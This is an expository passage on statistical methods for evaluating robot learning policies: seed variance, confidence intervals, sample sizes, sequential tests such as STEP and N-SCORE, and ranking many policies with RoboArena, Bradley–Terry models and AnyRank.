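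Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to 16 video games and found that several methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a given game.

### What recent studies report

Robotics papers now often mention several seeds, but a seed can set the random choices in testing as well as in training. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) used three seeds and 6,000 simulated trials per model on one benchmark; all three seeds repeated the test of one trained policy. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports 1,500 trials per model and condition in three seed groups, but only one training run per condition. Both papers state this clearly, though a reader who saw only "three seeds" in a results table could easily assume it meant three training runs.

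*PAVE* (2026) trained each method five times in simulation, calculated one score per run and used five as the sample size, regardless of how many trials each run had. Studies of physical robots often don't report even the variation between trials. *PhAIL* (2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and none gave confidence intervals.

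The simulated studies that do retrain often find small differences:

| Study | Training runs | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) | 5 per method | Standard deviation at most 0.7 points |
| *HIVE-Bench* (2026) | 3 for each of four image encoders | Standard deviation 0.2 to 1.7 points, same ranking each time |
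| *WorldToken* (2026) | 2 for each of 25 settings | Median difference 1.7% of the mean success rate, largest 25% |

If the between-run standard deviation is only 1 percentage point, the between-run part of the variance is 0.0001, and 50 trials of one policy estimate the method's performance almost as well as 50 trials spread over five policies. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on the method and task. These studies may also understate the variation on any one task. *HIVE-Bench*, for instance, averages over twelve tasks, so a run that does badly on one and well on another can have an ordinary average. The large exception in *WorldToken* also shows that a typical figure can be misleading.

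*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its policy beat a comparison policy by 3.6 points over about 10,000 pairs of simulated trials (p ≈ 8 × 10⁻²²). That p-value applies only to those two particular policies. Retraining gave better evidence for the method. Three further training runs on each of three groups of tasks all showed gains, and runs within a group differed by less than a point, though in one group only one of the three gains was statistically significant.

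Researchers can also pair training runs, much as evaluators pair trials. In *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), each run of the new method used the same seed and data order as a run of the baseline. On one benchmark, the baseline scored 86.4%, 87.7% and 86.9%, and the new method scored 88.0%, 89.6% and 88.8%. The standard deviation was 0.7 points for the baseline and 0.8 for the new method, but less than 0.2 for the paired differences. Pairing probably helps less in reinforcement learning, because two learners that start alike soon act differently and collect different data.

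### Retraining policies for a physical arm

Physical experiments with repeated training are rarer. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, taught a low-cost SO-101 arm to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. He compared two kinds of policy trained from scratch, ACT and Diffusion Policy, with two that started from large pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Each learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, usually with two to four seeds. Within each set, every run used the same demonstrations. Cowling tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, for a total of 1,340 trials, including some extra experiments.

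He first measured how much the test itself varied. In twelve cases he tested the same policy twice, and the two results differed by an average of two successes out of ten. Differences between training runs have to exceed this noise to be meaningful. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Policy | Demonstrations | Successes in ten trials, one figure per training run |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 7, 10, 10, 10 |
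| SmolVLA | 50 | 3, 9, 3, 6 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 | 6, 0 |

A single training run of SmolVLA on 50 demonstrations could have given a success rate of 30% or 90%. The measured rates had a variance of 0.083, of which about 0.021 came from having only ten trials per run. Subtracting that part leaves an estimated standard deviation between runs of about 25 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four runs, and the case stands out because those runs differed so much.

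The recordings suggest that results varied because some SmolVLA policies learned to stay still. The demonstrations began with a few seconds in which the arm did not move. With 200 demonstrations, the four policies failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten trials. When the arm did move, their success rates were similar. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same trials, found that the four policies' errors on recordings kept out of training differed by only about 1%, so a quick check on recorded data would not have revealed the difference.

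The Diffusion Policy run that scored 0 out of 10 scored 0 again when Cowling retested it, so that policy was probably bad rather than unlucky. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had done worse did better, with 7 successes to the other's 3, but its policy succeeded only twice when he retested it six days later.

For ACT and π0.5, the differences between runs were mostly no larger than chance could explain. Ten trials per policy can detect only very large differences, so training luck may still matter for them. Cowling also knew which policy he was testing, and he studied only one task on one arm. The experiment shows that variation between runs can be very large on a physical robot, but not how large it usually is.

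### When only one run is affordable

Repeated training takes a lot of computing time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor, and a large generalist policy may need far more. Requiring five training runs of such a policy for every paper would exclude most laboratories.

With one training run per method, evaluators can still show that one trained policy succeeds more often than another on the tasks and conditions tested, provided they run enough trials and use a suitable statistical test. They cannot show that the new network design, dataset or training rule caused the advantage. Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish demonstrations of what a system can do from scientific studies of how an algorithm behaves. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026), which used one training seed, limits its claims to the policies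 it tested by calling their differences descriptive.

Stable measurements within one training run do not show that other seeds would give similar results, because variance within a run is separate from variance between runs. A policy can score 70% in test after test while the next run's policy scores 40%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, defends some single-seed results by arguing that stability within a run does show this, but it limits the defence to bounded measurements and excludes claims that one way of training is better than another.

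When repeating the full training is impractical, researchers may still be able to fine-tune one pretrained model several times, which measures the variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. They can also retrain a smaller version of the model several times to get a rough idea of the variation, though a larger one may behave differently.

A very large gap can be persuasive too. If the between-run standard deviation is 10 points and each run is tested in unlimited trials, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 28 points only 5% of the time. For SmolVLA, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the threshold is about 70. Cowling compared two ways of fine-tuning π0.5, one of which adjusted 0.07% of the network's parameters and the other 17%. The first succeeded in 4 of 110 trials across 11 trained policies, and the second in 130 of 200 trials across 15. With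 a gap of 61 points, one run of each would very probably have given the same ranking.

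## Comparing two trained policies with few robot trials

Laboratories typically run 10 to 60 trials per policy, which is often too few to show even which of two trained policies works better.

### What one success rate shows

Suppose that a policy has a fixed but unknown success rate p, and that no trial affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

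P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A confidence interval works backward from the observed result to the values of p that could plausibly have produced it. The exact 95% interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out any value of p that would give a probability below 2.5% to a result at least as high as the observed one, or to a result at least as low.

If a robot succeeds in all ten of its trials, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate p is the value for which p¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.69. A policy that fails in almost a third of its trials could therefore, with some luck, succeed in all ten. The robot would have to succeed 72 times in a row to raise the lower end to 0.95.

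More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. The table shows three results with the same success rate of 70%.

| Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 35 of 50 | 55% to 82% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |

Many papers use a simpler formula for the 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of trials. It fails for a perfect score, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. The interval extends about 1/√n on either side of the measured rate, which is 14 percentage points with 50 trials.

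*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* warns that two policies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If one policy succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and another in 75 of 100, the exact intervals run from 50% to 70% and from 65% to 83%. These overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two policies were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

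### How many trials a comparison needs

The number of trials needed per policy depends on the two true success rates, p₁ and p₂. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For success rates of 70% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 trials per policy.

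| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar figure of 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%. Running both policies from the same starting arrangements can lower these numbers, by almost half in the shirt-folding example.

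With 50 trials per policy, the chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% is only about 21%. The measured gap must also reach about 17 points to be significant, so any laboratory that detects the true 10-point difference will greatly overestimate it. If papers with significant results are more likely to be published, published improvements will be exaggerated on average. Based on its own data, the large behavior model study similarly warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they run too few trials.

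### Three analyses of the pancake data

In the pancake task described earlier, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%), a difference of 19 percentage points. How strong is this evidence that A is better?

*Fisher's exact test* takes the total number of successes as given. Together, the two policies had 26 successes and 9 failures in 35 trials. If they were equally good, any 9 of the 35 trials would be equally likely to be the failures. The test counts the ways of choosing those 9 that give A three or fewer failures, then adds the ways that produce outcomes in the other direction no more likely than the observed one. These make up 26% of the total, so p = 0.26.

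*Barnard's test* assumes that both policies have the same success rate, calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and uses whichever rate makes that probability largest. Unlike Fisher's test, it does not fix the total number of successes. Suppose one policy succeeds in all three of its trials and the other fails all three. Three successes can fall among six trials in 20 ways, two of which give all the successes to one policy, so Fisher's p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With a common success rate p, Barnard's probability is 2p³(1 − p)³. This is largest at p = 0.5, so Barnard's p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

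Both tests keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but in small samples Fisher's test keeps it lower than necessary. Barnard's test therefore usually has more power, and is the better choice when the number of trials is fixed in advance. The pancake comparison is far from significant by either test.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues analysed the same data with a *Bayesian* method. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the trials. After k successes in n trials, the success rate has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, which is Beta(16, 4) for A and Beta(12, 7) for B. Drawing many pairs of rates, one from each distribution, and counting how often B's is higher gives a probability of 0.11 that B is the better policy.

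This 0.11 and Fisher's 0.26 do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the policies were equally good, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that B is better, given the data and the prior. An engineer who has to install one of the policies today should choose A, since the odds are about eight to one in its favour, but a researcher who wants to publish that A is better should run more trials.

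The number of trials matters as much as the success rates. If policy A succeeded in 5 of 6 trials and policy B in 6 of 9, the probability that B is better would be 0.28. With similar success rates over more trials, 150 of 180 for A and 110 of 170 for B, that probability would be below 0.0001.

The prior also affects the result when there are few trials. If the two policies differ only in a minor setting, their true success rates are probably close, and a uniform prior for each makes large differences seem too likely. A uniform prior also pulls very high and very low estimates towards 50%. In the large behavior model study, one single-task policy never set the breakfast table, but the average of its plotted distribution is above zero. This is because k successes in n trials give an average of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 2% for no successes in 50 trials.

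### Stopping when the result looks good

All these tests assume that researchers set the number of trials before they start. In practice, researchers see results one at a time and may be tempted to stop when the difference becomes significant, or to run ten more trials when it just misses significance. Each additional check increases the risk of a false positive.

Suppose a comparison counts only the pairs of trials in which exactly one of the two policies succeeded, and the successful policy wins the pair. If the policies are equally good, each wins such a pair with probability one half. A researcher hoping to show that the new policy is better checks the result after 5, 8 and 11 of these pairs, and stops as soon as the one-sided p-value is below 0.05.

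| Check after | Wins needed | Chance of a false positive at this check alone | Chance of a false positive by this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 pairs | 7 or more | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 pairs | 9 or more | 3.3% | 6.3% |

In the second row, eight pairs can turn out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. In 8 of them the new policy wins the first five pairs, so the test has already stopped. In another 5 it loses one of the first five pairs and wins all the others. The false-positive rate is therefore 13/256, or 5.1%. Each check is valid on its own, but running all three doubles the false-positive rate of the first.

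With larger samples, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce a false positive about 14% of the time, and ten checks about 19%. A researcher who kept checking indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between two identical policies. Stopping as soon as a Bayesian probability passes 95% raises the false-positive rate in the same way.

Snyder and colleagues found in simulations that repeating Barnard's test after every trial pushed the false-positive rate above the 5% limit. Dividing the 5% among all the planned checks keeps the rate within the limit, but with up to 100 checks, each one is so strict that the test loses much of its power.

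### STEP, a sequential test for success and failure

A sequential test is designed to allow repeated checking. In STEP, a test that Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers first choose the false-positive rate α and the maximum number of trials per policy. Three numbers describe the comparison at any point: the two policies' success counts and the number of trials each has had. Before the experiment, a program works out which combinations of these numbers allow the researchers to stop.

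The program calculates how likely each combination would be if the two policies were equally good. It then marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points, while keeping the total probability of reaching one within an allowance. The allowance grows by the same amount with each pair of trials, which is a tenth of a percentage point for a maximum of 50 trials per policy and an α of 5%. Since the policies' common success rate is unknown, the probability must stay within the allowance for every possible rate. The program checks this on a fine grid of rates.

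When the difference is large, the test can stop early. Snyder and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy, one of which had trained for much longer. One checkpoint succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy, or after 23 if the researchers had allowed for up to 500. Planning for a long experiment therefore adds few trials if the difference is large.

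Small differences still take many trials to detect. In a task that required a physical robot arm to put a carrot on a plate, the generalist policy Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA, another generalist policy, in 76. Octo's success rate fell to 59% when distracting objects were present more often. STEP could not decide either comparison, and the policy in the lead sometimes changed during the experiment. If the measured rates were the true ones, even a test designed using those rates would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of a decision. The formula above gives similar figures, 490 for the first comparison and 445 for the second.

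It is hard to choose a fixed number of trials in advance because the number needed varies by task. In simulation, with a stricter α of 1%, STEP needed 36 trials per policy to compare two versions of Octo at putting a spoon on a towel, 131 at putting an aubergine in a basket and 225 at stacking cubes, where one version succeeded in 3% of trials and the other in none.

### N-SCORE line by line

STEP works only when each trial is scored as a success or a failure. For progress scores, the large behavior model study used Welch's t-test, which requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance and controls false positives only approximately in small samples. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder and colleagues introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score that has a fixed minimum and maximum and has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

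The test tries to reject a *null hypothesis*, here that the new policy's average score is no higher than the old one's. It keeps a running number X, the evidence against this hypothesis, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose α and a maximum number of trials. Set X to 1 and a second number, ξ, to 0.
2. Run one trial of each policy and record the old policy's score r₀ and the new policy's score r₁.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).
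4. If X has reached 1/α, stop and conclude that the new policy is better. For an α of 5%, this threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, use all the scores so far to choose a new ξ between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.
6. If the trials run out first, stop without a decision.

One can think of X as the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets on the new policy. ξ sets what share of the money the gambler bets. The money grows when the new policy scores higher in a pair and shrinks when it scores lower.

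In the example below, ξ is 0 for the first pair, as the method requires, and 0.5 for every later pair to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Pair | Old policy r₀ | New policy r₁ | ξ | Multiplier | Evidence X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
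| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.05 |

The new policy has scored higher in four of the six pairs and lower in only one, but the evidence is still far below 20. If the new policy led by 0.5 in every later pair, the test would stop after eleven more pairs.

#### Choosing the size of the bet

A larger ξ makes the evidence grow faster when the new policy does well, but it also makes the evidence shrink more when results are mixed. Suppose the new policy wins one pair by a margin d and loses the next by the same margin. Together, the two pairs multiply the evidence by (1 + ξd)(1 − ξd) = 1 − ξ²d², which is less than 1 even though the two policies performed equally well. With ξ = 1, a single pair in which the new policy scores 0 and the old one scores 1 would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

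N-SCORE balances these effects by choosing the ξ that would make the evidence grow fastest if future scores resembled past ones. When trials are scored only as success or failure, the best ξ is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the probability that only the new policy succeeds in a pair and b is the probability that only the old one does. If the true success rates are 80% and 50%, then a is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, b is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the best ξ is 0.6. At that value the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 31 pairs. The real test takes somewhat longer because it has to estimate a good ξ from the scores.

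For continuous scores, the program sorts past results into bins to make this choice easier. A poor choice slows the test down but does not make false positives more likely, because the program always calculates the evidence from the exact scores.

#### Why a false positive is unlikely

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the true average scores of the old and new policies. The program fixes ξ before it sees the next pair of scores, so the average value of the next multiplier is

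E[1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)] = 1 + ξ(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the new policy is no better, μ₁ − μ₀ is zero or negative, so this average is at most 1 and the evidence can grow only by luck. The argument would fail if researchers could choose ξ after seeing the scores, because they could then bet only on the wins.

The threshold of 1/α comes from Ville's inequality. Suppose many laboratories compare two equally good policies with an α of 5%. Each starts with evidence of 1 and stops when the evidence reaches 20 or the trials run out. Since the evidence cannot be expected to grow, its final average across the laboratories is at most 1. The evidence is also never negative, so at most 5% of the laboratories can reach 20 without pushing the average above 1. This limit holds however long the experiment goes on, so researchers using N-SCORE can extend an undecided test, whereas STEP's guarantee ends at the maximum number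 of trials chosen beforehand.

The guarantee is

P(reject the null hypothesis, if it is true) ≤ α

In their main theorem, Snyder and colleagues reverse the conditional probability, giving it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true when the test has rejected it. The proof in their appendix establishes the correct version, the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new policies, of which 90 are exactly as good as the old one and 10 are better. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the laboratory can expect 4.5 false discoveries and 8 true ones. More than a third of the improvements it announces would then be false, even though the test works as intended.

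N-SCORE as described tests for an advantage in one direction only. To find out which of two policies is better, researchers can run a second test with the policies swapped. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the full α for each direction, because two policies almost never have exactly the same average score, and if they differ, only one of the two null hypotheses is true. Using α/2 for each direction is more cautious and raises the threshold from 20 to 40. *AnyRank* also extends the method to rankings of many policies.

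### What early stopping and progress scores save

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to stored results from the large behavior model study to compare fine-tuned policies with single-task policies on five long hardware tasks. They also applied STEP and an existing method called WSR, named after Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. WSR computes a confidence interval for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often researchers check it. They stop the trials when the interval no longer contains zero.

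The table gives the number of trials per policy that each method needed to reach a decision at the 5% level. A dash means that the method reached no decision in the 50 trials available.

| Task | STEP, success | N-SCORE, success | WSR, success | N-SCORE, progress | WSR, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a bicycle rotor | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cutting an apple | – | – | – | 29 | 29 |
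| Cleaning litter | – | – | – | 36 | 23 |
| Clearing a counter | 23 | 25 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| Setting a breakfast table | 15 | 19 | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| Total trials, both policies | 376 | 388 | 426 | 286 | 260 |

Testing all five tasks with a fixed 50 trials per policy takes 500 trials. With success and failure alone, N-SCORE would have used 388, or 22% fewer, because it can stop early. Adding progress scores reduced the total to 286, which is 26% below 388. Both N-SCORE totals count every undecided task as 50 trials per policy.

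On five simulated tasks with up to 200 trials per policy, early stopping reduced the total from 2,000 trials to 1,488, and progress scores reduced it further to 598. Progress scores accounted for nearly two thirds of the reduction in simulation but slightly less than half on hardware. They help only by letting a sequential test stop sooner, so they would have saved no trials in a test with a fixed number of them.

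The percentages depend on the fixed number of trials used as the baseline. Snyder and colleagues describe their choice of 50 per policy as arbitrary, and a larger number would have made the savings on the decided tasks look greater. The stopping times also come from a single set of results for each task. The methods would probably have stopped at different points on a new set, so the difference between 36 and 23 trials for cleaning litter is weak evidence of which method is generally faster.

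When trials were scored as success or failure, no method reached a decision on three of the five hardware tasks. Only the bicycle rotor task remained undecided with progress scores. Fifty trials did not provide enough evidence that one policy was better at installing the rotor, but this does not show that the two were equally good.

Comparing progress scores also supports a different conclusion from comparing success rates. After 29 trials per policy on the apple task, N-SCORE showed that the fine-tuned policy completed more of the steps on average, but not that it finished the task more often. Someone who needs the task finished should also compare success rates, even though they take longer to measure.

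#### Which method stops soonest

Simulated scores allow a fairer comparison of the methods because researchers can repeat each test many times. To test the methods on success-or-failure scores, Snyder and colleagues used 35 pairs of success rates and up to 1,000 trials per policy. On average, STEP needed 95 trials per policy, N-SCORE needed 118 and WSR needed 225. When the true difference was 10 percentage points, STEP and N-SCORE each detected it in about 96% of tests, while WSR detected it in 59%.

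STEP does not apply to continuous scores. For these, N-SCORE averaged 207 trials and WSR 247. In one comparison of two reinforcement-learning policies that balance a simulated pendulum, N-SCORE needed 267 trials and WSR 677. On the hardware tasks with progress scores, however, WSR used slightly fewer trials in total than N-SCORE.

STEP is therefore the natural choice for success-or-failure results when researchers can set a maximum number of trials in advance. N-SCORE is more flexible but a little slower, because its actual false-positive rate tends to be lower than α. For progress scores, the simulation evidence favours N-SCORE over WSR, but five hardware tasks are too few to show which is better.

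#### Reporting a rate after an early stop

A sequential test is most likely to stop early when luck has made the difference look larger than it is, so the success rates at that point tend to exaggerate the better policy's advantage, even when the test identifies that policy correctly. The ordinary confidence intervals described above are also not valid after an early stop, because they assume a fixed number of trials. Researchers who need to estimate the size of the difference can use an interval designed for repeated checking, such as WSR's, or continue to a number of trials they set beforehand.

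### When trials are not independent

All these methods assume that trials are *independent*, meaning that the result of one trial gives no information about the next, and *identically distributed*, meaning that every trial draws its conditions from the same range of possibilities. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated.

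Correlated trials give less information than the same number of independent trials. If researchers run m trials in each session and any two trials in the same session have a correlation of ρ, then n trials estimate a single success rate about as precisely as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent trials. For example, 50 trials in five sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to 50/1.9, or about 26, independent trials.

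Comparisons are more reliable if both policies run in every session. The argument for N-SCORE holds as long as, in each new pair of trials, a policy that is no better than the other has no expected advantage, given everything that has happened so far. Interleaving the trials in random order meets this condition even if the battery runs down, but pairing trials from separate sessions afterwards may not.

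When a test can stop early, the order of the starting arrangements can bias the result, which is not a problem with a fixed number of trials. Suppose a new shirt-folding policy is better on three starting arrangements and much worse on two others, so that it is worse on average. If the evaluator begins with the three favourable arrangements, the test may stop before the robot reaches the other two. Drawing the starting arrangement at random for each pair of trials prevents this.

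A sequential test's false-positive guarantee covers one sequence of trials from the first pair onwards, including those that went badly. Researchers undermine it if they reset the evidence to 1 after a bad start or drop a pair of trials because the new policy "should have" succeeded. Either gives the new policy another 5% chance of a false positive.

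## Ranking many policies on shared robots

Most published policies have never run on the same robot. Each laboratory usually tests its own policies, so a success rate of 80% in one laboratory and 70% in another may only mean that the second chose harder tasks. In 2000, Bryson, Lowe and Stein proposed a website to store test platforms, researchers' results on them and the agents that produced those results. A website can store simulators but not physical robots, so robotics projects have had to find other ways to share a test.

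### Common hardware and remote submission

One way to compare many policies is to test them on identical hardware. *RoboDojo* publishes the design of its test station so that others can build the same one, including the lighting.

The team also accepts policies by *remote submission*. The policy runs on its developer's computer, which receives camera images from the test robot over the internet and sends commands back. This way, all the policies control the same physical robots, and a company can test its model without handing it over.

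ManipulationNet standardises the tasks rather than the robots. According to NIST, the US standards agency, teams film their own robots doing set tasks, such as putting a peg into smaller and smaller holes. An AI system scores the performance and experts check the scores. The scores depend on the arm and gripper as well as the policy, so they are more useful to a factory choosing a robot than to a researcher comparing learning methods.

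### How RoboArena compares two policies

A central test site can offer only a few scenes, while a generalist policy is supposed to work in many. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore required conditions to match only within each pair of trials, a form of blocking across laboratories. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table, but chose their own tasks and scenes.

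A comparison goes as follows:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and supplies only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction for the robot.
3. The robot attempts the task with policy A. The evaluator restores the scene, and the robot tries again with policy B.
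4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one was better and explains why.

Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. The preference therefore contains information that the score lacks, though each evaluator chooses their own criteria for it.

A laboratory earns one credit for each comparison it runs and can use that credit for a comparison involving its own policy. It does about as much work as it would testing the policy on site, but the policy gets tested in many more places. Some institutions also donate evaluations to researchers who have no robot. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tests it, ready to stop the robot if it does something dangerous.

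To check whether paired comparisons rank policies well, Atreya and colleagues built a reference ranking. After each of 612 comparisons, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials across all seven policies. The average progress scores from these trials gave the reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched it better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

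The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the reference comes from the same scenes and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test used other scenes. The paired trials also make up 1,224 of the reference's 4,284 trials. The result is good evidence that a modest number of pairs can recover the ranking from a much larger set of trials in the same scenes, but weaker evidence about kitchens and offices that no evaluator visited.

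RoboArena is also poorly suited to finding out why a policy fails, because evaluators change the task, camera angle and objects all at once. Atreya and colleagues did not test what would happen if an evaluator deliberately gave false preferences.

### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn paired preferences into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. It gives each policy one number θ, its ability, and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two abilities:

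P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The odds that A wins are therefore e^(θ_A − θ_B) to 1. A program searches for the abilities that make the observed preferences most probable. Elo ratings in chess are based on the same idea but change after every game.

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B to C in 14 of 21. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so θ_A − θ_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and θ_B − θ_C = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Adding the differences multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 6 to 1, although evaluators have never compared the two. Evaluators can therefore rank many policies without running every pair.

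The prediction can be wrong. Suppose evaluators then compare A and C 14 times, and each wins seven.

| Pair | Observed | Model fitted to the first two pairs | Model fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 75% | 75% | 63% |
| B beats C | 67% | 67% | 55% |
| A beats C | 50% | 86% | 67% |

The model fitted to all the data matches none of the three results, because it gives each policy a single score, which cannot represent a policy that does well against one opponent and badly against another. This might happen with robots if A is good at picking up solid objects, C is good with cloth, and the pairs were compared on different tasks.

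Atreya and colleagues therefore proposed a version that sorts comparisons into groups of similar tasks:

P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)], summed over groups t

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), ν_t is the share of comparisons in group t, τ_t is the group's difficulty, and ψ_At is how much better or worse A does on that group than expected from its general ability. The first factor can be read as the chance that A does well, and the second as the chance that B does badly. A win is unlikely, and the comparison has little influence, when the task is so hard that the first factor is close to zero or so easy that the second is.

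The researchers choose the number of groups, and the program infers the rest from the preferences alone. This version matched the reference ranking better than the ordinary model. But it estimates many more numbers (about 50 for seven policies and five groups), so it probably needs more data to be stable.

### Why a ranking needs more evidence than a comparison

M policies form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so seven policies form 21 pairs and fifteen form 105. A complete ranking is correct only if it orders every pair correctly. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false claim across all the pairs.

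Suppose seven policies are equally good and a researcher tests all 21 pairs, each with a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. Tests that share a policy are not independent, which lowers the chance, but it stays far above 5%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 21 pairs, each test gets 5%/21, or about 0.24%. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within 5% whether or not the tests are independent. For N-SCORE, the sequential test described earlier, the evidence threshold for each pair rises from 20 to 420. Evidence tends to grow by a constant factor per trial when one policy is better, so reaching 420 takes about twice as many trials as reaching 20.

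### AnyRank

Bonferroni is wasteful because it reserves a share of the error budget for each pair even after the test has decided that pair. Badithela and colleagues designed AnyRank to redistribute that share among the remaining pairs. With three policies, three pairs and a total budget of 30%, each pair starts with 10%. After AnyRank has decided one pair, the other two have 15% each, and when only one pair is left, it has the full 30%.

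This can reuse the same budget because a correct decision uses up none of the permitted error. Suppose m of the pairs are exactly equal, so that any decision about them would be a mistake. Until the first mistake, all m pairs are still undecided, so each has at most α/m of the total budget. The chance of a mistake in any of them is therefore at most m × α/m = α.

This argument comes from Holm's procedure of 1979, which analyses data after an experiment has ended. AnyRank combines it with N-SCORE, so researchers can look at a partial ranking at any time and then continue testing. AnyRank also saves trials by using the rule that if policy A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

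AnyRank chooses at random which policy to run next, with higher odds for policies in undecided pairs that hold a large share of the budget. This preference is slight in the formula as printed, which changes the odds by at most about a tenth when the total budget is 10%. Badithela and colleagues credit the savings over Bonferroni to passing on the budget.

These savings depend on the number of policies and the gaps between them. With four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as a sequential Bonferroni test to decide every pair. On simulated data with a limit of 5,000 trials per policy, it needed 1,554 trials instead of 1,683 for five policies, and 3,259 instead of 5,191 for ten.

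#### Good and poor guesses beforehand

Researchers often have some idea of the ranking before they start, for instance from a simulator or a video model that predicts what the robot would do. AnyRank can use such a guess, called a prior, to divide the budget. If d_i is the predicted difference in performance for pair i, the pair's starting share is

α_i = α · e^(γd_i) / Σ e^(γd_j), summed over all pairs j

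The number γ sets how much weight the prior gets. If the predicted differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and γ is 10, the three pairs get about 70%, 26% and 4% of the budget. The easy pairs get the most so that the program can decide them quickly and reassign their shares to the hard ones.

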